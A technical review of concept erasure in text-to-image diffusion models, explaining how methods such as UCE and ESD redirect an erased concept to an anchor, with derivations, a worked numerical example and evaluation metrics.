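# Choosing what an erased concept is redirected to in text-to-image models

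## What concept erasure is and why it needs a destination

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that prompts naming a particular concept no longer produce pictures of it. The concept may be a painter's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character or nudity. The model should still be able to draw everything else it could before the edit.

After a concept is erased, the model still returns a picture when someone types the concept's name. Most methods therefore redirect the name to a new destination. For example, a request for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet for its scowl, produces some other cat, and a request for a Van Gogh produces a painting in no particular style. Researchers disagree about what the destination should be. The choice affects how thoroughly the concept is removed and how much else the model loses.

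### From prompt to picture

Most research on concept erasure concerns diffusion models. In training, varying amounts of random noise are added to images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts part of the prediction and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation this takes by running the process on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model used in most erasure experiments, follows this design.

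The prompt first passes through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embeddings of other tokens also carry information about a concept. In *MACE* (2024), Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with the embedding of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still generated a puppy.

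The embeddings then reach the image through layers of cross-attention, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The queries $Q$ come from regions of the unfinished image. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from multiplying each word's embedding by the learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The match between a region's query and a word's key sets how much that word influences that region, and the word's value is what it contributes there. Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Many erasure methods change only $W_K$ and $W_V$, which changes what a word does to the picture without altering the text encoder.

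Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, call the cross-attention layers a gateway to the prompt. Retraining only these layers removed Van Gogh's style mainly from images whose prompts named him. Retraining the other layers also removed parts of his style from images in other painters' styles.

One more mechanism matters for anchors. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without a condition, by randomly replacing the condition with a blank "null token" during training. At generation time the network makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

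$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z,\varnothing),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $z$ the noisy latent, $c$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the null token and $w$ the strength of guidance. In text-to-image models of the Stable Diffusion kind the null token is simply the encoding of an empty string, as *DiG-IN* (2023) sets out. The empty prompt therefore gives the model's unconditional prediction, its idea of a picture of nothing in particular. If an edit makes a name behave exactly like the empty prompt, the two terms above coincide and guidance has nothing left to amplify.

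### What erasure is for

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that every creator should be able to opt out of a large model at any time. Retraining the model for each request would be far too expensive. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) list other things a model's owner may want to restrict, including copyrighted characters, public figures and unsafe content.

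One older remedy is to filter the training data, which is expensive and only partly effective. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained for 150,000 hours of processor time on data without explicit images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through it, and a nudity detector still flagged 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) also cites cases where removing undesired content from training data exposed other undesired content, or where removing toxic content introduced new biases.

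Filtering a model's outputs is easier than erasing a concept from its weights. Stable Diffusion shipped with a checker that returns a black image when it detects something unsafe, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. They can also switch off methods that steer the model away from a concept during generation. An erasure that changes the weights is stored in the model file, so a developer can publish the edited model. However, Kumari and colleagues concede that someone with full access to the weights can train the concept back in.

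### The edit in general form

A broad family of methods shares one aim, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write in a form that covers most of the variants. With slightly different letters:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(e),\,f_{W}(a)\big)+\lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(R),\,f_{W}(R)\big).$$

$W$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change to them, $f$ is some behaviour of the model, and $D$ measures how far two behaviours differ. The concept to erase is $e$, the anchor is $a$, and $R$ is a set of other concepts. The first term penalizes differences between the edited model's response to $e$ and the original model's response to $a$. The second penalizes changes in the model's responses to the concepts in $R$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. If the anchor for Grumpy Cat is "cat", the edited model should respond to "a photo of Grumpy Cat" as the original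 model responded to "a photo of a cat", and its responses to other breeds should stay the same.

Methods differ in their choice of $f$ and in how they find $\Delta$. Fine-tuning methods usually take $f$ to be the predicted noise. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) write the first term as the squared distance $\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(a)\|^2$, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the edit. Training reduces this distance in many small steps. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used 1,000 steps per concept, and Kumari and colleagues report about five minutes per concept.

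Closed-form edits instead work on the keys and values. Because these are embeddings multiplied by a matrix, the objective becomes a least-squares problem, and a formula gives the best new matrix without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form method by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, takes under a minute. MACE, by Lu and colleagues, combines the two families. It first recomputes the cross-attention matrices by formula, then trains a small add-on module for each concept. The method of Upman and colleagues belongs to neither family. It also uses a formula, but it changes the values during generation and leaves the weights untouched.

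Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that training takes too much compute for the largest models, while closed-form edits tend to degrade images when many are applied in succession. They also point out that most evaluations of fine-tuning methods use diffusion models with the older U-Net architecture. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformers, and some, such as Infinity, do not use diffusion at all. Researchers have begun to develop erasure methods for newer generators, such as *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. But much of the evidence about anchors comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and how well it applies to newer models is an open question.

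### Words that change sides

These papers use the word "target" in conflicting ways. Kumari and colleagues call the concept to be removed the "target concept", but in the same paper the "target distribution" is that of the anchor, the concept that replaces it. Bui and colleagues use "target concept" for the destination, and in their test set the "anchor concept" of each group is the one they erase. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues call the values that the edit should produce "target values". *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on their method but uses "target" only for the erased concept and calls its replacement the "destination" or "guide" concept.

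Papers also use "anchor" in different ways. Upman and colleagues use "retained concept anchors" to mean concepts to keep. *TEA* (2026), which works on the text encoder, uses anchor prompts to mark the safe side of a boundary and never maps the erased concept onto them. Dropping "target" and giving the other terms fixed meanings helps distinguish the erased concept from its destination.

| Term | Meaning |
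|---|---|
| Erased concept | The concept to be removed |
| Anchor | The prompt, concept or embedding whose behaviour the edited model should show when a user asks for the erased concept |
| Retained concepts | Concepts that the method has explicit instructions to leave unchanged |
| Neighbour | A concept close to the erased one in meaning or appearance that should survive |
| Suppression | How far prompts for the erased concept have stopped producing it |
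| Collateral damage | Loss of the ability to draw concepts that were not to be erased |
| Re-emergence | The return of an erased concept under a synonym, a related context or another kind of input |

A neighbour is not always a retained concept. In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) deliberately withhold neighbours from the method and use them only for testing, such as checking whether the model can still draw Will Smith after Barack Obama is erased. Zhang and colleagues instead add some neighbours to the retained set. A good preservation score therefore means something different in each case, because only Zhang and colleagues' method is given neighbours to preserve.

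### How researchers measure success

The most common test is to generate a batch of images and count how many a classifier recognises as the prompted concept. Lu and colleagues established this format with ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats. After erasing one class, they generated 200 images each for that class, three synonyms and the nine other classes, and labelled them all with CLIP. Accuracy should be low on the erased concept ($\text{Acc}_e$) and its synonyms ($\text{Acc}_g$, for "generality"), and high on unrelated concepts ($\text{Acc}_s$, for "specificity"). Zhang and colleagues added accuracy on neighbouring concepts ($\text{Acc}_b$), which should also be high. This test is harder than the one on unrelated concepts because erasure tends to damage concepts close to the erased one.

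Researchers check for celebrities with a face recogniser from the image site GIPHY, and for nudity with a detector called NudeNet. Bui and colleagues use an ImageNet classifier and count an image as a hit if the concept is among its top five predictions. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a "concept reproduction rate", the share of images in which an object detector finds the erased concept. When someone is searching for a prompt that brings the concept back, the usual measure is the attack success rate.

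To combine the accuracies, Lu and colleagues take a harmonic mean:

$$H_o=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Acc}_e}+\dfrac{1}{\text{Acc}_s}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Acc}_g}} .$$

A harmonic mean is low if any one component is low. After Forget-Me-Not, an early fine-tuning method, was used to erase airplanes, CLIP still recognised 96.76% of the airplane images and 94.15% of those for synonyms, along with 98.32% for other classes. The method had barely erased the concept, yet an ordinary average of the three components would be about 36 out of 100, while the harmonic mean is 6.13. Zhang and colleagues also report $H_b$, which replaces unrelated concepts with neighbours. For celebrities, both teams use $H_c$, which drops the synonym term.

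The same paper by Zhang and colleagues introduces a Boundary Controlled Trade-off Score, which multiplies suppression by one minus the damage to other concepts. Suppression is capped once it passes a threshold, so suppressing the erased concept further doesn't raise the score.

CLIP score doesn't require a list of classes. It measures how similar an image is to a piece of text in CLIP's representation, so it should fall for prompts that name the erased concept and stay about the same for other prompts. For artistic styles, Lu and colleagues subtract the score on erased artists from the score on retained ones and call the result $H_a$. Kumari and colleagues add a "CLIP accuracy", based on whether an image looks more like the erased concept or the anchor.

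FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images through statistics of their features, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. Researchers often compute it on images for everyday captions from the MS-COCO dataset, as a rough check on general quality. When Lu and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID improved slightly, from 14.04 to 13.42, and they advise only that it stay within a reasonable range.

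FID also depends heavily on the set-up. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues report an FID of 15.09 after erasing 100 artists with UCE, while Lu and colleagues measured 77.72 after using UCE to erase 100 artists they chose themselves. The first team also set UCE to preserve the other 900 artists on its list, which may explain part of the gap. KID and CMMD are similar alternatives to FID. Kumari and colleagues use KID, and Chatthee and colleagues prefer CMMD because it agrees better with human judgement and gives more stable estimates.

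### What should appear instead

An edited model that produced grey static for every airplane prompt would score perfectly on $\text{Acc}_e$. Lu and colleagues require natural-looking output in their definition of success, but the accuracy figures do not measure this. Kumari and colleagues ask "what should be generated instead?" and leave the answer to the user. So do Chatthee and colleagues, who consider the ideal replacement inherently subjective. Barack Obama could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the substitute should be.

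Researchers use four main kinds of destination, or anchor, for an erased concept. The first is the empty prompt, which makes the model react to the erased concept's name as if the user had typed nothing; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues do this for nudity. Some related methods, which Weng and colleagues call anchor-free, name no replacement and only push the model away from the concept. The second is a superclass anchor, a broader category that contains the erased concept, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. The third is a sibling anchor, a different member of the same category, such as "dachshund" for "corgi". *Differential Vector Erasure* combines these two in a fixed rule, under which a language model picks the immediate parent category or, if there is no clear one, a distinctly different concept of the same kind. The fourth is an optimised anchor, which is found among the model's embeddings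 by a search or by gradient steps and may not correspond to any word.

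## How the anchor shapes the change to the model

All four kinds of anchor enter a closed-form edit at the same point in the formula, so we can work out how the choice of anchor affects other concepts before generating any pictures. UCE, the closed-form method of Gandikota and colleagues, is the simplest case.

### The formula for one erased concept

UCE edits the key matrix and the value matrix in the same way, so let $W$ stand for either. Let $e$ and $a$ now stand for the embeddings of the erased concept and the anchor, and let the columns of $C_0$ be the embeddings of the retained concepts. UCE looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

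$$\|(W+\Delta)e-Wa\|^2+\|\Delta C_0\|^2 .$$

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, give an equivalent form for several erased concepts. As in the general form of the edit, the first term covers erasure and the second covers the retained concepts. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero:

$$\big(\Delta e-W(a-e)\big)e^{T}+\Delta C_0C_0^{T}=0 .$$

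Collecting the terms in $\Delta$ gives the solution:

$$\Delta=W(a-e)\,e^{T}M^{-1},\qquad M=ee^{T}+C_0C_0^{T}.$$

This requires $M$ to be invertible, which it isn't if the retained concepts are too few to span the embedding space. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a retained term along every coordinate axis, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $M$.

The response to any other concept $c$ then moves by

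$$\Delta c=W(a-e)\cdot\big(e^{T}M^{-1}c\big).$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, so every concept moves along the same line, some further than others. The length of $W(a-e)$ sets the size of the shift, and $e^{T}M^{-1}c$ determines how much of that shift applies to $c$.

The anchor appears only in $W(a-e)$. Changing it can alter the size or direction of the shift, but not which concepts are shifted or their order from most to least affected. How strongly a concept $c$ is affected relative to others depends on its overlap with the erased concept, measured through $M$, which depends on the erased and retained concepts.

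Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (a different team from the one behind *SELECT*), use this to prove that the ratio of $c$'s movement to the erased concept's is $|e^{T}M^{-1}c|/|e^{T}M^{-1}e|$, which does not depend on the anchor. A retained concept that overlaps strongly with $e$ must therefore move a fixed fraction of the distance $e$ moves, even though the objective penalises that movement.

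*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation to decide which concepts to protect. It solves for the erasure alone, with only a penalty on the size of $\Delta$, and computes how far each candidate would move. It then protects the candidates that would move further than average. When only one concept is erased, changing the anchor multiplies every candidate's movement by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which ones are protected.

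How close two embeddings are depends on their distance after multiplication by $W$. If they lie far apart only in a direction that $W$ shrinks almost to zero, redirecting one to the other changes the model little. Li and colleagues use this elsewhere in their method when they vary retained embeddings along the directions that $W$ shrinks most, because those variants keep nearly the same meaning in the image model.

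### A worked example

The example below uses invented two-dimensional embeddings. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so each concept's response equals its embedding. Let $C_0C_0^{T}=0.5I$, which means the method resists change in general but has no named concepts to retain. Gandikota and colleagues show that in this case UCE reduces to TIME, an earlier editing method.

If the erased concept is at $e=(1,0)$, a neighbour is at $(0.8,0.6)$ and an unrelated concept is at $(0,1)$, then $M$ has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and $e^{T}M^{-1}=(0.67,0)$. The reach is 0.67 for the erased concept, 0.53 for the neighbour and zero for the unrelated concept.

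| Anchor | Position | Size of shift | Erased concept moves | Neighbour moves | Part of $e$ left along its old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Sibling | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Empty prompt, simplified to zero | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Distant concept | (0, −1) | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

For the sibling, $a-e$ is $(-0.4,0.8)$, which has length 0.89. Multiplying this length by the reach of 0.53 gives the neighbour's movement of 0.48. The unrelated concept does not move under any anchor, including the distant one.

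In every row the neighbour moves 80% as far as the erased concept, so no anchor can move the erased concept far without also moving the neighbour. The synonym barely moves the neighbour but erases almost nothing. The distant concept moves the neighbour most, but removes only as much of the old direction as the empty prompt does. The rest of its shift is perpendicular to the old direction, towards the distant concept, which erasure doesn't require.

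The last column is only a rough guide to suppression. With the sibling anchor, the edited response to the erased concept is $(0.73,0.53)$, only 0.09 from the neighbour's original position, so a prompt for the erased concept might well produce a picture of the neighbour. Most users would count that as a successful erasure, even though 0.73 of the old direction remains.

The empty prompt has the opposite problem, because it leaves the erased concept at $(0.33,0)$, which is shorter but points in the same direction. Sun and colleagues found that multiplying the key and value matrices by one half had a negligible effect on pictures of a cat, whereas a small rotation of the same matrices visibly changed what the model drew. A response that only shrinks may therefore stay recognisable. However, their test scaled the response to every word, while an erasure shrinks the response to one name and leaves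 the other words at their original strength. The real empty prompt also has a non-zero embedding, so redirecting to it rotates the response as well as shrinking it.

### Changing the reach

Adding the neighbour to the retained concepts helps protect it without changing the anchor. In the example, this cuts the reach to the neighbour from 0.53 to 0.25, but it also weakens the erasure, cutting the reach to the erased concept from 0.67 to 0.53. Reach is not simply closeness in meaning, because the unrelated concept, which did not move before, now has a reach of −0.30 and moves in the opposite direction to the others.

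Something similar may lie behind an odd result from Zhang and colleagues, who used UCE to erase "cassette player" from FLUX and then tested seven other kinds of object. Accuracy on loudspeakers, the kind most closely related to cassette players, rose from 93% to 95%, while accuracy on volleyballs fell from 39% to 26%. The paper describes the loudspeaker as one of the retained concepts in this test, which could explain why its accuracy didn't fall. The original model was also poor at drawing volleyballs, so that ability may simply have been easy to disrupt.

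Li and colleagues give a proof that UCE always moves the retained concepts by some minimum amount. When a single concept is erased, this is true if that concept overlaps with at least one retained concept. The proof omits this condition, and the unrelated concept in the example would be an exception if it were the only one retained. Real embeddings are rarely exactly perpendicular, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

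Both teams require $\Delta C_0=0$, so the edit leaves the retained concepts exactly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared this with UCE on ten object classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using identical anchors. When one class was erased, average accuracy on the other nine fell by 6.7 points under UCE and 2.4 under their method. UCE had a separate problem with two of the ten classes because their names have two words. Without those classes, the average drops are 5.0 and 1.9 points, so the reach of the edit made a large difference even with the same anchors.

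The UCE results in that comparison also vary widely from class to class. Redirecting "church" to "temple" lowered the scores of the other classes by 15.1 points, while redirecting "English springer", a dog breed, to "cat" did not lower them at all. Yet "temple" seems at least as close in meaning to "church" as "cat" is to "English springer". Because both the erased concept and the anchor differ between these cases, the comparison cannot separate the size of the change from its reach, but it shows that a close anchor can still do considerable damage.

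Holding concepts exactly in place has its own drawback. In the two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues' formula would keep the neighbour in place, move the erased concept all the way to its anchor and push the unrelated concept 1.33 times as far in the opposite direction, because two dimensions leave no other direction for the change. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but Li and colleagues point out that each independent retained concept uses one up. With a large and varied retained set, their method can only hold the concepts approximately in place or retain fewer of them.

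### What the linear picture leaves out

The formula treats a concept as a single fixed vector, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens. UCE matches the last token of the erased phrase to the last token of the anchor. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is why it failed to erase "golf ball". With "sphere" as the anchor, they say, the model received something like "golf sphere" and kept drawing golf balls. A classifier recognised golf balls in 56% of the images. Gandikota and colleagues reported only 0.8% for the same class in their own test of UCE, so the failure depends on details of the set-up, perhaps including the anchor.

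Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing every token of the phrase. Accuracy on the erased class fell from 12% to 2%, and the drop in accuracy on other classes shrank from 20.8 points to 16.2. They attribute these figures to "golf ball", but the starting values match those for "cassette player" in their main results.

A word's embedding also changes with its position in the prompt and the words around it, so an edit that leaves a retained concept's listed embedding unchanged can still disturb the concept in an actual prompt. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason other classes still lost 2.4 points under their method. On FLUX, they edited the embedding layer, before position and context have any effect, and the loss was 0.6 points.

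Fine-tuning complicates matters further, because the predicted noise is not a linear function of the weights. For one very small training step, the change in the prediction for $c$ is proportional to

$$J_cJ_e^{T}\big(\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(e)\big),$$

where $J_c$ records how the prediction for $c$ responds to each weight, and $J_e$ does the same for $e$. The gap between anchor and erased concept still drives the change. But $J_cJ_e^{T}$ is a matrix, where UCE has a single number, so it can turn the shift as well as scale it. The anchor can then influence which concepts feel the edit, and over many steps $J_c$ and $J_e$ change too.

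Bui and colleagues nevertheless start from the intuition that redirecting "English Springer" to "Dog" should change the weights less than redirecting it to "A photo" or the empty prompt, which matches the linear picture. They also found that, whichever anchor they use, the damage is mostly limited to concepts close to the erased one. This is consistent with the anchor having little effect on how far the damage spreads.

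The length of a shift doesn't show whether the new response still makes a good picture. In the example, the sibling and the empty prompt move the neighbour by similar amounts, 0.48 and 0.53. The sibling moves it to $(0.59,1.03)$, closer in direction to another member of the same category. If the concepts were dog breeds, the neighbour might pick up some of the sibling's features and still be a convincing dog. The empty prompt moves it to $(0.27,0.60)$ and shortens it by a third, which could weaken the word's influence on the image. A shift towards a sibling may therefore do less harm than an equally long shift elsewhere, but this would need to be tested on generated images.

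A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that a shorter shift doesn't necessarily weaken suppression. They erased "church" from FLUX using two anchors: "factory", and the point closest to "church" among all weighted combinations of "tower" and "factory", which by construction is at least as close as "factory". Accuracy on churches fell from 99% to 12% with "factory" and to 3% with the combination, which also caused a slightly smaller loss on other classes (0.1 points against 0.3). The experiment covers only one concept, but its result goes against a strict tradeoff in which only a longer shift can erase more.

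### Erasing many concepts at once

For several erased concepts, let the columns of $E$ be their embeddings and the columns of $A$ their anchors, in the same order. The solution keeps its shape:

$$\Delta=W(A-E)E^{T}M^{-1},\qquad M=EE^{T}+C_0C_0^{T}.$$

Another concept $c$ then moves by a sum with one shift for each erased concept:

$$\Delta c=\sum_i \big(e_i^{T}M^{-1}c\big)\,W(a_i-e_i).$$

Shifts that point the same way add up, and opposing shifts partly cancel. Suppose the developer in the worked example also erases the concept at $(0.6,0.8)$ and sends both erased concepts to the empty prompt. The neighbour, which lies between them, now moves 0.75 instead of 0.53. Computing the two changes separately and adding them would move it 1.05. The joint solution does less damage because $M$ accounts for the overlap between the two erased concepts.

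When all the erased concepts share one anchor, the edit subtracts from $c$ a mixture of the erased concepts that resembles $c$, and adds some amount of the anchor. The more faces a developer erases, the more closely some mixture of them can match a face the developer meant to keep.

Li and colleagues tested UCE on celebrities, using "person" as the anchor for each one. The face recogniser identified at most 0.2% of the erased celebrities, but accuracy on 100 retained celebrities fell from 89.66% to 71.19% after 10 erasures, 31.94% after 50 and 20.92% after 100. The damage extended well beyond faces, with the CLIP score on everyday captions falling from 26.53 to about 13.5 after 50 erasures.

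Sun and colleagues followed the same design but found a different pattern. In their runs, UCE kept 76.79% accuracy on retained celebrities after 100 erasures, but the recogniser still identified 58.67% of the erased ones, compared with 2.45% after 10 erasures. The weights on the two terms of the objective may explain the contrast, since a heavier weight on the retained concepts would preserve them better but suppress the erased ones less. In both sets of runs, UCE could not both suppress the erased concepts and preserve the retained ones as the list of erasures grew.

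Gandikota and colleagues had more success with artists, although the damage grew with the number erased. They erased varying numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and retained the rest. They then used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare images made before and after the edit from the same prompt and starting noise. LPIPS rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.13 after 10 and 0.30 after 100, although CLIP score barely fell. After 500 erasures, CLIP score had dropped from 31.32 to 21.06. Each extra erasure in this design also removes an artist from the retained set, so the model is changed more and protected less. In a separate test with 10 erased artists, retaining 500 or more others left almost no interference with artists who were neither erased nor retained.

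Different anchors can also conflict when two erased concepts have nearly the same embedding. A linear map cannot easily send them to very different places, so least squares produces a compromise between the anchors. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such conflicts by finding the directions that many erased embeddings share, and adds a penalty that restrains the weights along those directions. Sun and colleagues instead treat the erased concepts as a group, without matching each one to its own anchor. Sending similar concepts to a common anchor avoids the conflict, but their shifts then point in nearly the same direction and add up on any neighbour that overlaps with several of them.

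## Naming no replacement: the empty prompt and related methods

The empty prompt is the only anchor that can be used for every concept on any erasure list, so a developer who uses it doesn't have to pick replacements. This is an advantage when replacements are hard to find. "Cat" is an obvious stand-in for Grumpy Cat, but it is unclear what the sibling of nudity would be, and a painter's style can belong to several overlapping movements. For a list of 2,000 names, someone would have to choose and check 2,000 stand-ins. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) single out the work of writing surrogate prompts by hand as an obstacle to extending erasure to new concepts.

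Fairness is another argument for naming no replacement. If requests for one actor return the face of another, the second actor appears in pictures that nobody meant to make of them. A developer who redirects "Barack Obama" to "U.S. president" also makes an editorial decision on the user's behalf, while one who names no replacement decides only what the model will stop drawing.

### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

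Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs nothing except the concept's name. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution of images they would like the edited model to produce when a prompt names the erased concept $e$:

$$P_{\theta'}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta}(x)}{P_{\theta}(e\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

Here $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces image $x$ with no prompt, and $P_\theta(e\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is an example of the concept. Dividing by $P_\theta(e\mid x)$ makes an image less likely the more it resembles the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

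A diffusion model never computes these probabilities, but its noise prediction stands in for the gradient of their logarithm. By Bayes' rule, $P_\theta(e\mid x)$ is proportional to $P_\theta(x\mid e)/P_\theta(x)$. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)-\eta\big(\nabla\log P_\theta(x\mid e)-\nabla\log P_\theta(x)\big),$$

and replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the training signal:

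$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z,e)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,e)-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what the concept's name adds to the prediction. When Gandikota and colleagues multiplied it by ten and decoded it into an image, they could see the concept's style and attributes.

In each training step, the model being edited first generates a partly denoised picture from a prompt naming the concept. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with the empty prompt. The formula combines the two predictions, and the step adjusts the weights to move the edited model's prediction for the name towards the result. The model generates its own training pictures, so nobody has to collect any.

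If $\eta$ is zero, the bracketed term vanishes and the model is trained to make the same prediction for the concept's name as for the empty prompt. This is the objective of Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), from *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). With a positive $\eta$, ESD moves the target past the empty-prompt prediction, directly away from the concept's original prediction. At $\eta=1$, the target is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the concept's original prediction is, but on the opposite side.

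Classifier-free guidance then widens the difference between the two methods. Write $d$ for the bracket, and suppose that training succeeds perfectly and leaves the unconditional prediction alone. Putting each model's prediction into the guidance formula gives:

| Model | Prediction for the name | After guidance of strength $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $\epsilon(\varnothing)+d$ | $\epsilon(\varnothing)+(1+w)\,d$ |
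| SDD | $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ | $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ |
| ESD | $\epsilon(\varnothing)-\eta d$ | $\epsilon(\varnothing)-(1+w)\,\eta d$ |

Gandikota and colleagues measured image quality with a guidance setting of $1+w=7.5$. With that setting and $\eta=1$, an ideal ESD model would steer away from the concept as strongly as the original model steered towards it, while an ideal SDD model would steer in neither direction.

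Stronger erasure with ESD also does more damage to unrelated images. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and then generated 1,000 images for each of ten kinds of everyday object. At $\eta=1$, ESD removed 83% of the nudity and lowered the accuracy of an object classifier by 7%. At $\eta=3$ it removed 88% and lowered accuracy by 14%, and at $\eta=10$ it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. The strongest setting therefore removed nine percentage points more nudity than the weakest, but the drop in accuracy was almost five times as large. The experiment did not include $\eta=0$, so it doesn't show how much ESD gains by going past the empty prompt.

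### The user study on artists

Gandikota and colleagues also asked people whether ESD had removed the styles of artists whom Stable Diffusion users were known to imitate. They chose Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. For each, they collected 40 works from the top image search results and wrote 40 prompts such as "art by [name]". They paired each artist with a similar human artist, for example Kinkade with Nicky Boehme, and collected 12 to 25 works by the similar artist.

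Thirteen participants gave about 170 responses each. For each response, a participant saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. The version of ESD in the study retrains only the cross-attention layers. The two methods compared with it, Safe Latent Diffusion and the common trick of entering the artist's name as a "negative prompt", leave the weights unchanged and steer away from the artist during generation.

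| Sixth image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Original Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| ESD | 1.12 |

ESD's rating is close to the lowest possible. Participants found its images much less like the artist's work than paintings by a similar human artist. When a prompt named an artist who had not been erased, participants were more likely to accept ESD's images as genuine than the two competitors' images.

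This is good evidence of suppression, though from a small group, but weaker evidence about what the erased names were redirected to. Participants judged only who had made an image, so a good painting in another style and an incoherent image would both have scored near 1. The study also has no model that redirects names to the plain empty prompt, so the low rating cannot be attributed to the extra push.

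### The empty prompt is a destination too

The main objection is that a method without a named replacement still sends the concept somewhere. In *CRCE*, which builds on ESD, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) call ESD's training signal an "anchor noise prediction". The word "anchor" fits because the unconditional prediction is as definite as the prediction for "cat". It reflects the mixture of pictures in the training data, which no developer selected as a substitute for anything.

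The mixture can include the erased concept. If some share of a model's unprompted pictures are nudes, perfectly redirecting "nudity" to the empty prompt would still produce nudes at that rate. The rate would be negligible for a single celebrity but might not be for a broad concept.

ESD's division by $P_\theta(e\mid x)^\eta$ deals with this problem, and in doing so it changes the rest of the mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's unprompted pictures come in three kinds:

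| Kind of picture | Share with the empty prompt | Probability of counting as nudity | Share under ESD's formula, $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 40% | 0.01 | 90.5% |
| Clothed portrait | 40% | 0.10 | 9.0% |
| Nude | 20% | 0.90 | 0.5% |

The prompt "nudity" now produces almost no nudes, but it also produces far fewer clothed portraits, because clothed portraits resemble nudes more than landscapes do. It mostly produces landscapes, though nobody chose them as the replacement. Similarly, the images least like a given celebrity contain no people, which may be why *TEA*, in its own tests of ESD, found a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of the images for erased celebrities.

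This objection is strongest when the prompt is little more than the erased concept's name. In a longer prompt, the remaining words still guide the picture, and Gandikota and colleagues report that erasing an artist left the content and structure of the prompted scene intact. A developer can find out in advance what the empty prompt yields by running the original model with no prompt. A developer who approves of the results has chosen an anchor, even without naming a replacement. Experiments that vary only the anchor could test how well this choice compares with the alternatives.

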